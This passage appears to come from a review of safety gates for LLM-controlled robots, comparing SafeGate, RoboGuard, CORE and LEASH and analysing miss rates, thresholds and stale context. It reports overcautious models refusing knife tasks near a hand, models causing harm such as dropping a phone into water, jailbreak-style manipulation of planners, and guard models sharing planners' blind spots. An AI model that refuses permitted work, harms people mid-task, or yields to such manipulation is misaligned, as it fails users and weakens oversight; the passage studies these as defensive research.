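GPT-4o alone blocked 40 safe commands. SafeGate used the same model, so the improvement must come from how it organises the decision. This is the paper's most useful finding. SafeGate's advantage over SELP on safe commands is less certain, since a difference of six could be chance. The comparison on missed hazards, of which SELP had 26, is also slightly unfair because SELP's designers assumed that the original command was safe.

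Zero misses out of 100 is encouraging, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. The same team created the templates and the test commands, so the hazards in the test may resemble those in the library more closely than the hazards in a stranger's requests would.

SafeGate did worst on the ambiguous commands, where it should have asked for more information. It asked in only 13 of 46 cases, while GPT-4o alone asked in 42. Obi and colleagues suggest that SafeGate could resolve some of the ambiguity by reasoning, but they acknowledge that its deferrals need more work. They don't report how many of the other 33 commands it authorised. SafeGate may have done well on safe commands partly because it tends to ask fewer questions.

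The second test used 30 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. Some combined things that were harmless separately, some left out essential information, and some created a danger that would appear only after the task was finished. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten scenarios with missing information, because a command such as "bring the bottle to the person" doesn't break any rule by itself. But the test contained no harmless tasks, so a gate that refused everything would also have blocked all 30.

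The contracts were meant to be tested on a real robot. Obi and colleagues report that the templates caught unsafe commands, that SafeGate requested a new template for an unfamiliar hazard, and that the invariants were a useful safeguard during operation, but they give no numbers. The benchmark ended before SafeGate wrote any contracts, and in the simulator SafeGate blocked every task before it needed a contract, so there is no measurement of how often the contracts would prevent an accident or stop a robot needlessly.

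## The case for letting an AI model interpret the scene

SafeGate needs a new template whenever a hazard falls outside its library, which could happen often with a hospital robot. Its engineers might write one rule for wet-floor signs and another for evacuation tape, and the next day a porter might put a chair across a doorway to keep people out. A person understands at once what the chair is for, but a robot following a rule about distances treats it as an obstacle to drive around.

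In their *Science Robotics* article, Robey and colleagues argue that robots need safeguards that take account of context. According to Penn Engineering, they contrast robots with chatbots, which can refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the circumstances. George Pappas, the senior author, says a robot has to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous "because of what's in the room".

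Barez, a co-author, compares these robots with self-driving cars. Engineers can work out many of a car's safety limits beforehand because cars follow traffic laws on mapped roads, but a hospital room has no equivalent of traffic laws.

Preventing collisions may take little more than a laser scanner, but understanding the scene matters when the danger depends on what something is or means, as with the chair, a line of traffic cones or a phone about to go into a bowl of water.

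To avoid leaving safety to a single model, Robey and colleagues propose written rules in the AI's instructions (sometimes called a constitution), checks at several stages, and training data that includes information about safety. The systems RoboGuard, CORE and LEASH put parts of this into practice. Five of the article's nine authors also worked on both RoboGuard and CORE, so the results from those two systems aren't independent support for the argument.

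### From a general rule to a formal constraint

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. People supply general rules, and a language model interprets them for the robot's current surroundings. The paper calls this model the "root of trust". RoboGuard shields it from the user's command, so a manipulative request can't influence it directly.

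The model writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over a sequence of steps. Suppose the hospital has a rule to stay out of areas under evacuation, and the robot's map lists the east corridor as one. The constraint would be:

*always NOT (robot in east corridor)*

Another constraint could set the order of two steps:

*NOT (hand over package) until (nurse's badge scanned)*

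Ordinary software turns these constraints into an automaton, a simple state machine that checks at each step of the plan whether every constraint still holds. If the third step is to enter the east corridor, the automaton detects a violation there. A solver then produces a plan that satisfies the constraints and changes the original as little as possible.

The solver checks every constraint it is given, but it can't add missing ones. If the language model fails to connect the evacuation rule with the east corridor, the solver will approve the route.

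In tests where people deliberately tried to manipulate the planner, the robot executed 92.3% of unsafe plans without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. It completed all safe tasks in both cases. The planner and the guard both used GPT-4o, an older model, so the 92.3% doesn't show how often a current planner would be dangerous, especially in ordinary use.

RoboGuard did much worse in other people's tests. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison in simulated homes, found that it reduced the average rate of harmful outcomes under attack from 47.7% to 23.9%. It also let through many unsafe commands in the SafeGate tests. Differences in rules, tasks and planners could all have contributed to these weaker results. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate, current description of the surroundings, and it can't protect against hazards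 the description leaves out.

### From a camera image to a no-go area

Ravichandran and colleagues tried to do without that description. Their system, CORE, produced the wet-floor sign example. It starts with a loose instruction such as "follow pedestrian social norms" and infers the rest from camera images.

The vision-language model has to give its answer in a fixed form. It names the things that matter for safety and attaches one of four spatial operators to each:

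| Operator | Area it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ON | A surface that a robot could drive on | The corridor floor |
| NEAR | The place where an object stands | A desk |
| AROUND | An object and a band of space around it | A wet-floor sign |
| BETWEEN | The area enclosed by several objects | A line of traffic cones |

The model marks some of these areas as safe and others as dangerous. A second AI model finds the named objects in the image. Ordinary software then subtracts the dangerous areas from the safe ones and uses depth readings to place the result on a floor grid with 20 cm cells.

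The system counts the safe and dangerous points the camera has recorded in each cell. The robot may enter a cell if at least half of its points are safe, so a cell with 30 safe points and 10 dangerous ones is open. Because the counts accumulate, a cell with a new spill stays open until its dangerous points outnumber its safe ones, including those recorded while the floor was dry.

A control barrier function keeps the robot inside the safe area. This is a formula that limits the robot's movement as it nears a boundary. With the setting that Ravichandran and colleagues used, the limit is:

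*speed towards the edge (m/s) ≤ 0.25 × distance to the edge (m)*

The delivery robot could approach the edge at 1.0 m/s from 4 m away, but only at 0.5 m/s from 2 m and 0.1 m/s from 0.4 m. It could still drive along the edge at full speed. Within these limits, software chooses the movement closest to the one requested. The calculation resembles the speed ramp for separation monitoring, except that an AI model locates the edge.

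### How CORE performed

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. They designed unsafe tasks that obstacle avoidance alone couldn't handle, such as a route through a line of cones, and safe tasks in which the robot should carry on normally. They ran 12 tasks five times each and compared CORE with three alternatives:

| Method | Safe tasks handled correctly (out of 30) | Unsafe tasks handled correctly (out of 30) |
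|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 30 | 29 |
| CORE | 29 | 28 |
| General rules from a language model, written in advance | 28 | 5 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 | 0 |

The zero in the last row was inevitable, given how the researchers chose the tasks. The five in the row above, however, suggests that general advice, such as avoiding hazard signs, doesn't help much until something connects it with the objects in view.

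The first row shows that the robot did slightly better with correct rules supplied beforehand than with CORE, although the difference is too small to mean much. The experiment therefore supports using an AI model where nobody knows the site in advance. Hospital staff know their building and could write down most of its permanent rules, then use the model to handle temporary obstacles, such as a chair in a doorway.

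On a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE handled 13 of 15 safe tasks and 13 of 15 unsafe ones correctly. In one of the four failures, the vision-language model was too cautious and blocked a safe route. The other three came from failing to recognise things or putting them in the wrong place. Understanding what a sign means is of little use if the robot gets the sign's location wrong.

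CORE used Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open vision-language model from 2025. On 100 images from the experiments, it correctly identified 91% of safe areas and 85% of dangerous ones, taking 4.1 s per image. Without writing out its reasoning first, it took 2.8 s, but its accuracy on safe areas fell to 61%. Qwen3-VL 30B took 26.6 s and was less accurate than Gemma overall. Newer models would probably do better.

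Ravichandran and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the robot will enter a dangerous area that it hasn't detected. The limit depends on how many times the model looks ahead before the robot covers a set distance (4 m in their calculation). Over that distance, the model looks ahead about once at 1.0 m/s and about three times at 0.3 m/s.

If each look had an independent 85% chance of detecting a hazard, one look would miss 15% of hazards and three looks would miss about 0.3%. Real looks are not independent, because a sign that is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. The proof allows for this by using a lower detection rate and reserving part of the permitted risk for scenes the model never interprets correctly.

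This guarantees that at least 90% of trips will avoid dangerous areas, provided the assumptions about detection are right. A hospital robot that makes 1,000 trips a month could still enter such areas on 100 of them. Ravichandran and colleagues estimated the detection rate from images of their own test environments, so a hospital would have to repeat that work before relying on even the 90% figure.

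### LEASH and the moment of release

LEASH is a safety system for robot arms that large AI models control directly. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that these models could cause harm without hitting anything. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. A program that checks only for collisions would have allowed both.

LEASH gives the planner and the safety gates the same written policy of 13 rules. One rule tells the robot to keep electrical devices out of liquids, and another tells it to respect known allergies. The system then makes three kinds of check, each using current camera images:

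- The task gate reviews the user's instruction before planning starts, and can end the task.
- The action gate reviews each movement that the planner proposes.
- The commit gate pauses a long movement just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something.

The last check exists because a safe plan can become dangerous while the robot carries it out. In one test, a cat jumps into a laundry basket after the robot has picked up a dumbbell to put there. Permission to carry the dumbbell to the basket doesn't include permission to drop it in. Zhu and colleagues call each permission a lease, which covers one task, action or release and expires when that ends rather than after a set time.

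If the action gate or the commit gate refuses, the planner has to find another way or give up. Neither gate can end the task itself, because Zhu and colleagues don't think the reviewing model is accurate enough to make that decision.

The reviewer is usually Jev, a "decision model" that returns a score between 0 and 1 instead of writing an answer. The task and action gates allow anything that scores above 0.5. The commit gate's threshold is only 0.3, which is surprisingly lenient for actions that may be irreversible.

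*CATWAY* (2026), a paper on how robots should decide when to act, ask or refuse, criticizes existing robot gates because their thresholds aren't linked to the costs of errors. If a score were the true probability that an action is safe, the link would be simple:

*allow if probability of safety > H / (H + R)*

Here *H* is how bad a harmful action is, and *R* is how bad a needless refusal is. If harm is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold should be 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.3 is right only if a needless refusal is more than twice as bad as harm.

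A score of 0.3 may not mean a 30% chance of safety. Zhu and colleagues presumably don't believe that dropping a dumbbell on a cat has a 30% chance of being safe. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that Jev's probabilities were well calibrated on yes-or-no grading questions, but that doesn't establish what its scores mean for robot movements. A hospital would need to measure how the scores relate to safety before choosing a threshold.

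### What LEASH changed

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, each run three times per planner, and on 13 tasks with a real arm, each run once. They counted near misses as harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand without dropping it.

| Planner | Harmful simulated runs out of 276, without → with LEASH | Harmful real runs out of 13, without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
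| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51 → 4 | 5 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 169 → 35 | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25 → 16 | 2 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 → 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 → 5 |

The reductions for Astra, Sol and Luna in simulation are too large to be chance. The real-robot results are much less certain, because the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20% even though none occurred in 13 runs.

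It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the gates. The planners received the written policy only when LEASH was on, so the policy alone might have prevented much of the harm. The task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe goals in simulation, and Astra and Sol refused the rest themselves. Zhu and colleagues decided that testing every component separately would cost too much, but a single extra test, with the policy and no gates, would have shown how much the gates added.

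The accuracy figures for the action and commit gates are also inconclusive. More than 99.9% of the actions they approved for Astra and Sol were safe, but those planners rarely proposed dangerous ones, so a gate that approved everything might have scored nearly as well. Blocked actions never ran, so nobody could tell how many were blocked needlessly.

LEASH didn't make Astra noticeably less useful. On tasks that called for more than a refusal, Astra succeeded safely in 141 of 189 simulated runs without LEASH and 136 with it. With LEASH, Astra did better on some kinds of task and worse on those that required it to remember earlier instructions.

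Two of the tasks on the real arm were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and putting a small knife down close to a hand. Astra, Sol, Claude and Gemini completed neither, with or without LEASH. In development, the models started at once when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the models have built-in rules that make them overcautious near people. This caution avoids injuries, but it could make the models hard to use in a hospital, where people are everywhere.

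### The same scene, a different verdict

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses its words partly at random. Developers can often reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero. Some models don't allow that, and Rao and Callison-Burch had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at a temperature of 1.

Removing the randomness wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. In CORE's two simulated failures from misreading the context, the model recognised the hazard only in later images, when it was too late. In defence of AI interpretation, a person might also overlook a sign at first, and looking several times helps if the robot moves slowly enough.

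The variation makes accidents harder to investigate. With RoboGuard, an auditor can read the constraints the model wrote and rerun the solver. If the east corridor is missing from them, the mistake is obvious. With LEASH, the auditor has the images and a score, such as 0.46, but no explanation of how Jev produced it.

### When the planner and the judge make the same mistake

A second AI model is a useful check only if it detects dangers that the first one missed. Suppose a planner makes 20 dangerous requests. A second model that misses 10% of dangers, independently of the planner's errors, lets 2 through. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the planner and misses 80% of these requests, it lets 16 through.

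A guard model may make the same mistakes as the planner it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more similar as models improve. RoboGuard's tests used the same model as both planner and guard.

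Using a different kind of model may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev with three language models on 5,003 grading decisions. In the cases where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The study involved grading text, and some of the apparent errors may reflect differences in how people interpreted the grading scale. The result is still a warning for LEASH, which uses Jev to check language models.

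In the LEASH tests, Astra and Sol refused the unsafe goals that Jev's task gate missed, which is some evidence that they don't share all of Jev's blind spots. They may have refused because they had read the policy and had more time to reason.

Designers can also give the AI judge different information from the model it checks. RoboGuard's judge doesn't receive the user's words, so the same persuasive story can't fool both models. A laser scanner is even more independent because it doesn't interpret words or pictures. It can replace the AI judge only for some hazards, though, because it can't recognise others, such as a peanut allergy.

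### Slow answers

GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, was the most accurate task gate Zhu and colleagues tested, and Astra safely completed more tasks with Luna as reviewer than with Jev. However, Zhu and colleagues judged Luna too slow. When they first tried it as the reviewer, each check took about 20 s. A task needed ten or more checks, which would add at least 200 s to runs that averaged about 245 s without LEASH. They later put each check at about 12 s.

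Jev takes about 1.5 to 2 s per check. Across the Astra and Sol simulations, LEASH increased the average run time by only about 4 s. That increase is less than the time ten checks would take, perhaps partly because the task gate ended some runs before the planner did anything.

A slow answer from the model is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because the scene may change before it arrives. CORE handles this by having the model update the map every few seconds while a much faster controller keeps the robot inside the mapped safe area. This works for a stationary sign but poorly for a child who runs into the corridor, so a robot that uses CORE still needs a fast distance sensor.

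### Testing a policy written in prose

Engineers can test the rule "battery at least 20%" with readings just above and below the limit. LEASH's policy requires an "appropriate, stable, and clear" place to put an object, but that requirement has no similar boundary to test. A cushion might be appropriate for a phone but not for a hot pan. Rewording one rule could also change the model's scores for unrelated actions, so a hospital would have to repeat all its tests after each edit.

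Supporters reply that engineers can test the policy on examples, as Zhu and colleagues did. They varied the objects within each type of task, replacing the phone and the bowl of water with a camera and coffee, or a hair dryer and a basin. A model that handles all of these can probably generalize beyond a single scene.

But the policy closely matches the benchmark. Both cover electrical devices and liquids, flames and paper, metal in heating appliances, children's spaces, and medication and allergies. The results show that the system can apply a written rule to objects that the rule doesn't name. They are weaker evidence that it can recognise a hazard that no rule covers, which is the main reason for wanting an AI model. A better test would have one group write the policy and another, who hadn't seen it, choose the hazards.

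### Who makes the final decision

The systems differ in how much they leave to the AI model:

| System | What the AI model provides | How the system makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | Constraints for the current surroundings | A solver checks and corrects the plan |
| CORE | Safe and dangerous areas | An optimiser limits the robot's movement |
| SafeGate | Hazards and missing facts | A fixed procedure authorises, defers or rejects |
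| Contextual Safety Filtering | A match between the scene and written rules | A calculation corrects the movement |
| LEASH | A safety score | A program compares the score with a threshold |

All five end with a deterministic step, but in LEASH that step only compares two numbers. The model has already judged the particular action, and nothing else in LEASH checks that judgement. The other four use the model's output to set up a separate calculation, which engineers can test in the ordinary way.

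A deterministic final step doesn't correct a false premise. If CORE's model marks a dangerous floor as safe, the optimiser will let the robot drive across it. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, a paper on voice-controlled exoskeleton arms, concludes from earlier work on guardrails that filtering decisions is not enough to guarantee physical safety. Barez likewise demands safety layers that don't depend on the AI.

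A robot can use an AI model's interpretation of the scene without relying on it if the model can tighten limits but never loosen them. In the hospital, the model could lower the robot's speed cap from 1.0 to 0.3 m/s when it detects a crowd, or block a doorway when it detects the chair. It could not raise the cap above the outer limit or switch off the distance sensor. If the model missed a hazard, the robot would be no less safe than without it. The model could still stop the robot needlessly. It also couldn't make justified exceptions, such as letting the robot drive through a line of cones during a fire, so a member of staff would have to authorise them.

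## Whether context-dependent gates outperform fixed ones

A gate that reads live inputs should make fewer mistakes than one that doesn't, as long as the inputs are good enough. Few experiments test this directly. Many compare a new system with a "static" one, but researchers use that word in different ways. Some call a check static because it runs only once, before the robot moves. Engineers who design factory cells use the word for a safety zone whose size never changes, even though a scanner watches the zone all day. A rule that is static in either sense may still use context.

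### Six systems in one simulation

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin et al.) compared six systems on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base, using 1,000 randomised trials. Each trial paired one of six robot skills with one of four "environment profiles", sets of rules for different settings. The profile for a space shared with people, for example, requires human approval for riskier actions.

In half of the trials, the robot requested an action it had no authority to take. In the other half, it started a permitted action during which something could go wrong, such as the arm pushing too hard or a person coming close. Another test measured how often the robot recovered from failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path.

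| System | When it checks | Unauthorised actions blocked | Later violations detected | Failures recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | Never | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Static rule | Before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Checks built into each skill | Before and during | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | Before the action | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | Before the action | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
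| Full system | Before and during | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

(AutoRT is an earlier system that screens robots' tasks against a written "constitution".)

The static rule ran only once and missed violations that depended on the setting, such as a missing approval. The AutoRT-style and RoboGuard-style filters also ran only once but did check the setting, so the table shows the effects of checking the setting and of later monitoring separately. Checking the setting raised the share of unauthorised actions blocked from 59.5% to 96.2%. Monitoring the robot afterwards did not raise that share further, but it caught 61.3% of the problems that arose later.

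The rise to 96.2% is the closest result here to a test of fixed rules against context-dependent ones, and it favours the context-dependent ones. But the static rule was a weak baseline. Qin and colleagues report that it missed entries into forbidden zones, which a fixed rule can often prevent by checking the requested destination against a list.

The 61.3% is much less informative. The simulation draws a random number to determine whether the gate detects a problem, and the researchers set the chance of success at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the profile. Those values average 0.6, so this setup made a result near 60% almost certain. It made a score of zero equally certain for gates that stop checking once the robot moves.

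Qin and colleagues also varied this setting. At 1.0, the gate detected 96.4% of violations and no unsafe action continued. They argue that a lower setting avoids false alarms, but they don't report false-alarm rates for the different settings, so these results alone give no reason to choose a setting below 1.0.

The gate detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, the result that would worry a hospital most. It monitored people's distance only under the shared-space profile, which the simulation selected in about a quarter of trials, so the detection rate mostly reflects how often the monitoring was on.

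The system's high recovery rate has little to do with context. When Qin and colleagues removed live monitoring from the full system, recovery fell only from 93.0% to 89.9% in that set of runs, but it fell to 31.1% when they removed the component that plans recoveries. This is a good reason to plan what a robot should do after a failure, whether its gate uses fixed or context-dependent rules.

Qin and colleagues built all the competing systems themselves. Their RoboGuard-style filter checks a request against the rules, then checks it again with force and speed limits that are 10–15% stricter. Their description doesn't mention the language model that the real RoboGuard uses to interpret the scene, so the result is weak evidence about RoboGuard itself.

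The full system refused none of the 493 authorised requests in the trials. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear distinction between authorised and unauthorised actions, and they expect needless refusals in practice. They have not yet tested the system on a real robot.

### The shield that stopped the robot

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, which has the same lead author, reports that a safety gate scored well for the wrong reason. The gate, which the paper calls a shield, screened every small movement of a simulated robot. It was context-dependent because some of its checks used the live position of the robot's hand.

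The researchers ran 50 episodes of each of six tasks with the shield on and 50 with it off. They injected bursts of unsafe commands, such as commands to move too fast or towards the edge of the workspace. On the five tasks that used one arm, the shield cut violations by 98.2% to 100%. In a block-stacking task, violations fell from 10,072 to zero.

With the shield on, the robot broke few rules because its arm barely moved, and it never completed a task. The configuration included a keep-out zone 10 cm wide, which the software widened by 8 cm on every side, making a 26 cm wide box in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. Whenever the hand was inside the box, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros. This happened to between 75% and 100% of commands, depending on the task.

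The success rates alone would be weak evidence for this, and the share of discarded commands is far more convincing. Five of the six tasks had a success rate of zero even with the shield off, and on four of those, untrained software was controlling the arm. On the sixth task, success fell from 2% to zero with the shield on, a difference of one episode in 50.

An earlier version of the test had another fault. The simulator never passed the hand's position to the shield, so the software substituted zeros for the missing coordinates. That point was inside the keep-out box, so the shield blocked everything. Supplying the real position didn't fix the problem, because the box was still in the way. If the box had been somewhere else, the same fault could have made the shield allow movements it should have blocked.

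The shield also checked less than its configuration implied. Its "force" check was a speed limit, and on the two-arm task its checks covered only the first arm. That task had 6,099 violations with the shield off and 3,973 with it on.

A gate that refuses everything gets a perfect score if researchers count only violations, so they should also count completed work. The paper also recommends testing a gate on a movement known to be safe and useful before testing it with attacks. That would probably have exposed the problem with the keep-out box at once. These problems aren't specific to context-dependent rules, since a badly chosen fixed rule can also stop a robot from working.

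### Fixed and moving zones in factories

Factory studies measure useful work better because manufacturers care about output. They usually compare a fixed-size stop zone with one that the system recalculates as the robot moves. Both zones respond to people, so the comparison shows how much a rule gains from using more context, but not how either zone compares with a speed cap that ignores people.

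*Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration* (Scalera, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that resizes the zones around a robot arm while it works. According to *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, this method cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a static version of ISO's 2016 method. It saved up to 26.5% compared with another dynamic method, so how a system calculates its moving zone also matters. Both figures are best cases, and neither comes from real production work.

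*Data-Driven Configuration* found a smaller gain in two operating factory cells. It used camera recordings of where people walked over several shifts to propose a better size for the stop zone. In the cell it describes in detail, the boundary moved from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

The new zone was still fixed. The camera had no control over the robot, and a safety engineer had to review the proposal before anyone used it. A factory can therefore get some of the benefit of context without using it live, by studying it beforehand and choosing a better fixed limit.

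The smallest zone isn't necessarily the best. A large zone lets the robot move quickly, but people who are only passing through keep stopping it. A small zone causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move slowly enough to stop within a shorter distance. The method replays the recorded walking paths against each possible zone, counts the stops, and chooses the zone that loses the least time. In this invented example, each stop costs 15 s:

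| Zone | Stops per hour | Time lost to stops | Time lost to slower movement | Total lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 12 | 180 s | 0 s | 180 s |
| Medium | 5 | 75 s | 72 s | 147 s |
| Small | 2 | 30 s | 216 s | 246 s |

Confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing all their data, and they report no stop counts for the real cells. They also warn that results from two cells are only indicative.

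*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) measures how much a moving safety zone lengthens production time. Its software surrounds each section of the arm with an imaginary sphere that grows as the robot speeds up, and recalculates the spheres every 0.1 s. Total production time was 11% longer than when the robot never stopped or slowed for anyone, so even a perfect zone could have cut it by only about 10%. The comparison doesn't show how much time the moving zone saved compared with a fixed one.

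Smaller separation distances can also reduce safety. Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe static and dynamic safety zones for the same small arm. In the static mode, the arm stops if a person comes within 800 mm of its base. In the dynamic mode, it slows to a quarter of its normal speed at that distance and stops only if the person comes within 200 mm of its wrist or elbow.

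The 200 mm limit looks too short. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues assume that the arm needs 0.4 s to stop from half speed and that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. Even if the arm stops from quarter speed in half that time, the separation formula gives about 400 mm. The arm might be too light and slow to injure anyone at that speed, but then its safety depends on limited force rather than on separation. A fair comparison would use fixed and moving zones that protect people equally.

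Amaya-Mejía and colleagues ran all their experiments in the static mode, so they did not measure how much time the dynamic mode would save. Their camera system detected 91.5% of the cases in which someone was inside the stop zone.

### How accurate a gate has to be

In the corridor example from the start, 20 of the robot's 1,000 requests (2%) are dangerous. We can assign a penalty of 1 to each needless refusal and 1,000 to each harmful action. These penalties are illustrative, and a hospital would have to choose its own.

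Refusing everything blocks all 980 harmless requests, for a penalty of 980 units. A context-dependent gate that blocks 5% of the harmless requests incurs a penalty of 49 units for false alarms. Each missed hazard adds 1,000 units, so the gate does better than refusing everything only if it misses fewer than 0.931 of the 20 hazards on average, or about 4.7%.

The general formula needs four quantities. The share of requests that are harmful is *p*, and *H* is the cost of harm in needless refusals. The gate misses a fraction *m* of hazards and raises false alarms on a fraction *f* of harmless requests. The average costs per request are:

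*context-dependent gate: p·m·H + (1 − p)·f*

*refusing everything: 1 − p*

The gate costs less when:

*m < (1 − p)·(1 − f) / (p·H)*

The limit changes a great deal with the cost and frequency of harm, but much less with the false-alarm rate:

| Harmful requests | Cost of harm | False alarms | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 5% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 100 | 5% | 47% |
| 2% | 10,000 | 5% | 0.47% |
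| 0.2% | 1,000 | 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5% | 0.86% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 50% | 2.45% |

A gate can catch most hazards and still do worse than refusing every command. The context-dependent gate in the original corridor example caught 18 of the 20 hazards and raised 30 false alarms. If a harm counts as 1,000 units and a needless refusal as 1, the gate's total loss is 2,030 units, more than twice the loss from refusing every command. The gate has the lower loss only if a harm counts as less than 475 needless refusals.

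The comparison is very different if the fixed rule allows everything. That rule results in a loss of 20,000 units here, and a gate with 5% false alarms has a smaller loss even if it misses 99% of the hazards.

A hospital would normally have options between those two extremes, such as a low speed cap everywhere. Suppose the cap prevents all the harm, and delaying a harmless trip counts a tenth as much as refusing it. The fixed rule's total loss is then only 98 units, so the context-dependent gate has to miss fewer than about 0.25% of hazards to do better. If the gate slows the robot after an alarm instead of refusing the request, its false alarms count for less and the limit rises to about 0.47%, which is still much harder to meet than 4.7%.

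A speed cap doesn't prevent misuse, so a hospital has to do this calculation separately for misuse and for collisions. It may find that a fixed rule is better for one and a context-dependent rule for the other.

Showing that a gate is accurate enough also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 4.7%, testers would need about 63 independent hazards with no misses. For a limit of 0.25%, they would need about 1,200.

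The hazards also have to be whole encounters rather than single camera images. A camera that detects people in 91.5% of images misses them in 8.5%, which is above the 4.7% limit. It takes many images as people approach, so it may still detect nearly everyone in time. However, as with CORE, the repeated images aren't independent.

### The missing experiment

The tests of SafeGate, RoboGuard and LEASH compare whole systems. None of these studies keeps the planner and tasks the same while removing scene state, health telemetry and caller identity one at a time, so they can't show which input made the difference.

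Qin and colleagues came closest to testing whether context-dependent gates outperform fixed ones when they removed parts of their gate. Without the part that requires human approval, the gate blocked 79.3% of unauthorised actions, down from 97.2%. But they removed components of the gate rather than its inputs, and the simulation generated approvals at random instead of checking who was asking.

A better experiment would use one planner and a fixed set of errands, including some with weak brakes, people in the corridor or callers without the right authority. Researchers could record the planner's requests and give the same ones to every version of the gate, much as *Data-Driven Configuration* replays the same walking paths against every zone. They would also need live runs, because a recording can't show how a planner may find another way to finish the errand after a refusal.

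Removing one input at a time could hide how the inputs work together. Weak brakes matter most when somebody is nearby, so braking data may look nearly useless in a gate that can't detect people. Testing all eight combinations of the three inputs, from none to all three, would reveal this. The comparison should also include the best fixed rules available, such as a low speed cap and a careful list of permitted destinations.

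The choice of hazards would largely determine the overall score. If no errand in the test involves an unauthorised caller, checking the caller's identity will seem to add only delay. Researchers should therefore report missed hazards, needless refusals and completion times separately for each type of hazard, so that a hospital can weight the results by how often it expects each hazard.

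## What happens when the context is out of date

A gate can read accurate input, apply the right rule and still approve an action that is dangerous by the time the robot carries it out. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in half a second, so someone 1.5 m from the robot when its camera takes a picture may be only 0.7 m away when the wheels start to turn. The delay can be much longer if the gate waits for an AI model to review the picture. In early tests of LEASH, Zhu and colleagues tried a general-purpose model that took about 20 s per check, long enough for the person to walk 32 m.

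### From decision to effect

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) studies this delay in factories. In its main example, a planner built on a language model requests the restart of a conveyor that stopped while its station was waiting. The request is based on the production line being in run mode and a gripper being open. Planning takes about a second, and the request may then wait for an operator to confirm it. Meanwhile, somebody may pause the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still correctly written, but it could now start the conveyor while a person has their hands in it.

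The command passes through five stages. The times here are invented, but the short intervals are similar to those in the experiments:

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planner decides to restart the conveyor | 0 s |
| Validation | After an operator confirms the request, the gate checks its age and assumptions | 6.000 s |
| Last check | The gate checks them again | 6.003 s |
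| Release | The gate sends the command towards the controller | 6.004 s |
| Effect | The controller starts the conveyor | 6.012 s |

D'Agati and colleagues built a gate called XAIR and a request format called the Action Intent Schema. Each request must include the time of the decision, how long the decision stays valid and the conditions it relies on, such as "the line is in run mode". The gate can then check those conditions without knowing how the planner reached its decision.

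Each request has a freshness window, which limits how old the decision may be at validation, and a deadline, which limits how old it may be at the last check. The restart request above is 6 s old, so it passes validation with a freshness window of 10 s.

### Old readings, late changes and undone changes

The simplest failure is relying on a reading that is too old. D'Agati and colleagues tested a gate that used a local copy of the plant's state and never refreshed it. It was the fastest of the gates that checked conditions, but it released every command that a change in the plant had made wrong. The slowest gate, XAIR, released none of them.

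Time limits help with old readings, but they depend on how closely the clocks agree. If the planner's clock and the gate's clock may differ by 0.1 s, a gate with a 5 s deadline should refuse any request that appears to be more than 4.9 s old. The limits also have to allow for transport delay. When this delay exceeded the freshness window in the tests, the gate refused valid commands as well.

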